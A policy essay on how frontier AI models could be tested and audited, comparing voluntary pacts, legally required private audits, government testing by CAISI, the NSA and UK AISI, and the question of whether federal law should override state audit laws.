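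The main weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse access, narrow it or end it. If testers ask for another month with a model just as a competitor is about to release its own, a developer that has only made a promise can launch anyway and accept some criticism. A competitor that promised nothing won't face even that criticism, which gives careful developers a reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

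Voluntary pacts have also been vague about enforcement. In 2023 seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to their word. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pact that includes independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

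Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But by November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

### Private audits required by law

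A legal testing requirement covers every developer above a threshold, including those that would never invite a tester. It can also set the same rules on access, pay and publication, so testers don't have to negotiate them with each company. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes independent verification as a possible middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review.

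Auditors may come to serve the companies they audit. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because the clients choose and pay them. The false readings in Gujarat suggest that this concern is realistic. Illinois officials have no explicit power to write detailed rules that would prevent such competition. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, therefore wants a federal agency to license auditors and set minimum standards for their work.

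Developers could also gain influence through the tests. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous abilities also defines what counts as dangerous. If developers wrote the benchmarks, the industry would in effect regulate itself, even under a strict and neutral law.

Companies may also comply with the wording of a law without revealing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which meets California's transparency requirements with a short framework. The framework describes xAI's safety practices in general terms, so an auditor has few specific promises to check.

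Smaller developers worry about the cost. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of yearly revenue for a company with $20 billion, but 1% for one with $500 million, the Illinois threshold. For the smallest company that the FRONTIER Act would cover, three such audits would equal 30% of its three-year revenue, but only 1.5% of the $1 billion it had spent on AI. A company that can spend that much on AI can probably afford an auditor. The burden would be harder to justify if lawmakers lowered the thresholds without making audits cheaper.

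### Testing by governments

Only governments can safely run some tests. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. Another example, from former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, is testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*). Government testers also don't depend on developers' fees.

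The number of developers is manageable too. Khan counts roughly five at the frontier and questions why the United States would build an industry of private assessors for them. The government uses such assessors in FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud services, because there are too many products for officials to check themselves. But Khan accepts that the work will grow as companies produce more versions of their models and use more of them internally, so a mixture of public and private assessors may make sense.

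#### CAISI's agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of American developers covered to five. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 2024 and had both been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The September pact covers a different group of companies, since Meta and Nvidia signed it but Microsoft didn't.

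The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can test them in classified environments, with help from experts across the government.

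CAISI does this with a staff of roughly 30. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years, for a current total of about $15 million a year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A bill in the House would raise that to $20 million and give CAISI a permanent basis in law.

#### The June executive order

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, the main role in a separate testing programme. Under the order, agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical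 infrastructure. The programme is voluntary, and its benchmarks don't cover biological weapons or most of the other risks in developers' frameworks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they might find it hard to contradict the government agencies that fund them.

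Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Qualified testers are scarce, so duplicating work takes time they could spend on other tests. A second test can still be useful as a check on the first, but only if the two groups can compare their methods and findings.

#### Secrecy

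Governments have good reasons to keep test questions and lists of weaknesses secret, but the American government has withheld much more. A few days after CAISI announced its May agreements, the White House had the announcement deleted, saying it would conflict with the coming executive order, according to Gold's sources. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

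The White House hadn't published its framework for the new hacking tests by September 10, more than a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government could have described its general method and conclusions without revealing the questions. Without that information, a hospital or power company can't use the results to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, and independent researchers can't point out errors.

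#### Political pressure

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned within months, and in November CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

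One episode shows how little influence CAISI had. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

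Anthropic called the government's action overblown, and the model later became available again. Bullock argues that, whether or not the danger justified the decision, the government was improvising a licensing system with powers Congress had designed for other purposes. Anthropic had no established procedure for challenging the evidence. The government can therefore block a model even without a testing law, but a law could at least specify what evidence the government needs and how a developer can appeal.

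Governments can also have their own interests in a test's result. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court ruled against the label in August. If the department had also been responsible for the official safety test, Anthropic would have had reason to doubt that it was fair.

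#### The British institute

UK AISI has over three times CAISI's staff. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because the Associated Press leaves out CAISI's loan, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The institute has close links to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that the British tests are better, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

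UK AISI shows that a government can fund a capable team of testers and let them publish their findings. But the institute has no direct regulatory powers, and most frontier models come from American companies. If one of them stopped sharing its unreleased models, the institute could still test the public versions but could no longer find problems before launch.

### What the developers want

Anthropic and OpenAI both support some compulsory testing, but disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

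| Position | Testing before release | Who could stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | The developer, though officials used export controls against Anthropic | Has sought to override them |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | The developer | Would override those on the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Testing modelled on aviation regulation | The government | Supports stricter ones until there is a federal standard |
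| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators wouldn't need a licence | The government, if it convinces a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some |

In OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes. Each developer would decide whether to release its model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI argues that no single institution should act as gatekeeper. Khan thinks this approach could work for most risks but is weak for catastrophes, because a court case afterwards can't undo the damage.

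OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. If CAISI could evaluate two models a month and four arrived at once, two could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, or funding it to keep up with the number of models. An extension alone would help with an occasional rush, but if four models arrived every month, the backlog would grow by two a month until CAISI had more staff.

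Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse its release. By October, the company was circulating a softer draft bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. The company may have changed its mind since June, or may have written a bill it thought Congress could pass, but in either case the June proposal is no longer a reliable guide to what it will accept.

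#### The dispute over Massachusetts

The companies' disagreement is clearest in Massachusetts, where the Senate has voted to require independent reviews of frontier models at least every 120 days. The reviewers would make their own judgment of a model's catastrophic risks, regardless of the developer's framework. The state would publish their findings but couldn't use them to halt development. Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Google, like OpenAI, disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

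OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. Fowler says the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison describes the extra work fairly well, but it also shows that the Illinois audit would miss some dangers, just as checking a car's lights and wipers would miss a dangerous engine.

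OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay models that could help defend computer systems. As Ryan describes the proposal, developers would need regular reviews, not permission for each release, so any delay would probably come from the staff time the reviews take. Apollo's placement at OpenAI uses six people for four months. At that rate, reviewing five developers continuously would take 30 people. The industry had a few hundred safety testers at the start of 2026, enough to staff these reviews, but not if many states each required a separate one.

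### Should federal law override state laws?

Developers don't want to comply with dozens of different testing laws, and OpenAI argues that Congress should turn the parts that state laws share into one national standard. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House published in June 2026, would have combined federal audits with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a much broader ten-year ban.

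Many civil-society groups also opposed the new ban. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that federal rules would be "just words on paper" without enough staff to enforce them.

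Supporters of audits didn't necessarily support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action backed the draft's independent verifiers but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. The industry group NetChoice worried instead that aggressive audits could expose companies' trade secrets.

Bullock would accept a strong federal system of audits and reporting that replaced state laws on the same risks. But model development affects many other subjects. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so a rule about selling chatbots to children might fall under the ban if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. The ban would also stop states from responding to new problems until it expired. Congress could avoid most of these problems by listing the duties it wants to replace instead of banning a whole category of laws.

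### Do audit laws have to wait for better methods?

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that state laws could be overridden before the federal system is ready to replace them. The plan depends on tests for loss of control, measures of how fast AI is improving itself, and a supply of certified assessors, none of which are ready. Congress could override state laws in a day, but building the federal system would take years. If Congress cancelled the Illinois audits in 2027 and the federal system wasn't ready until 2030, the audits due in 2028 and 2029 would not happen, and nothing would replace them.

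One reply is that methods won't appear until a law creates demand for them. An accounting firm has little reason to hire biologists and AI engineers for clients who may never come. If it knows that several large developers must hire an auditor in 2028, it can start recruiting now. Bullock similarly argues that a federal agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in the middle of a crisis, so Congress should start building it early, even if the first results are poor.

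The reply is right about the number of auditors but less convincing about their quality. Gujarat's audit rule created plenty of demand, and auditors met it with audits that cost less than proper measurements. Khan gives another discouraging example. In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't decided which incidents count.

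The objection matters more for some duties than others. An auditor checking whether a developer finished its promised tests before release needs dates, records and interviews, which accountants and lawyers already know how to use. Khan also considers public safety reports fairly easy to require, because companies already publish them and existing laws provide templates. But an auditor would have no accepted test for whether a company can keep control of a self-improving model. Lawmakers can therefore require the simpler checks now and phase in the harder ones, while leaving state laws in force until the federal replacement is working.

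A starting date alone won't produce good methods, so the government could pay for trial audits during the waiting period, with two teams independently examining the same company. If the teams reached very different conclusions, the method wouldn't be ready for deciding whether to block a model, but their reports might still reveal faults the company could fix.

### Legal protection for certified developers

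Lawmakers could also reward developers for accepting outside checks. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom promoted a system in which a developer could choose to have an independent body certify that it met a high standard of care, for example on children's safety. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that this would make the system less risky than ordinary industry practice.

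If certification reduced developers' legal liability, they would seek out testing without a law forcing them to. Suppose a company expects lawsuits to cost it $40 million a year, and a $5 million certification would halve that. The company would save $15 million. But a lenient certifier would save it the same amount and probably ask for fewer expensive changes. People harmed by the product might also get less compensation or none.

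Fathom backed an early version of California's SB 813 and planned to bring back a revised one in 2026 with a different form of protection. The final law only lets a court consider an audit as evidence, and does not give certified developers the legal shield described in early coverage.

This gives developers a smaller incentive but probably a better one. A thorough audit should persuade a judge or jury more than a superficial one, so the company has some reason to choose a good auditor. But an audit that found serious faults could help the person suing, which might discourage companies from commissioning one voluntarily. Making audits compulsory avoids that problem because companies can't choose to go without one.

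### Combining the routes

California already combines two of the routes to some extent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach behind the state's transparency law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence so that public bodies can check it. *Trust but Verify* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones now, but may expose people to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives them better evidence for later rules.

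The report presents California's law as a first step and says the state still needs a stronger evaluation system and more information about serious incidents. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Its reasoning is sound, but so far California has trusted companies more than it has verified their claims. The state doesn't require an audit, and xAI's brief framework shows how little a company can disclose.

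A fuller combination would give each kind of tester the work it does best. When a developer finished a powerful model, the law would require it to give CAISI a version without safeguards, and government experts would test whether that version could help with weapons and cyberattacks. A licensed private auditor that already knew the company would check whether staff had followed the framework and whether the monitoring of internal agents worked. CAISI and the auditor would both publish their main conclusions, and a regulator would see the full reports.

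Voluntary work would continue alongside this. METR might try a new way of measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research, on terms that METR and the company could change every month. If other testers got similar results with the same method, the regulator could add it to the compulsory assessment. Developers who took part early would have some influence over the method, so an outside team should test it before it became a legal standard.

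The combination would still need a rule for disagreements. If CAISI found a serious danger and the private auditor didn't, the regulator could require a short delay and ask a third team to repeat the disputed test. Without such a rule, the developer would quote the more favourable report.

Combining the routes would also give some protection against political interference, but only if different people controlled them. An official who could dismiss CAISI's director, revoke private auditors' licences and override state laws could weaken all the checks at once. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the head of the licensing body a fixed term and leaving state audit duties in place as a fallback. If the White House then told CAISI to stop testing, a private auditor would still have a legal right to enter the developer's offices and a duty to report what it found.
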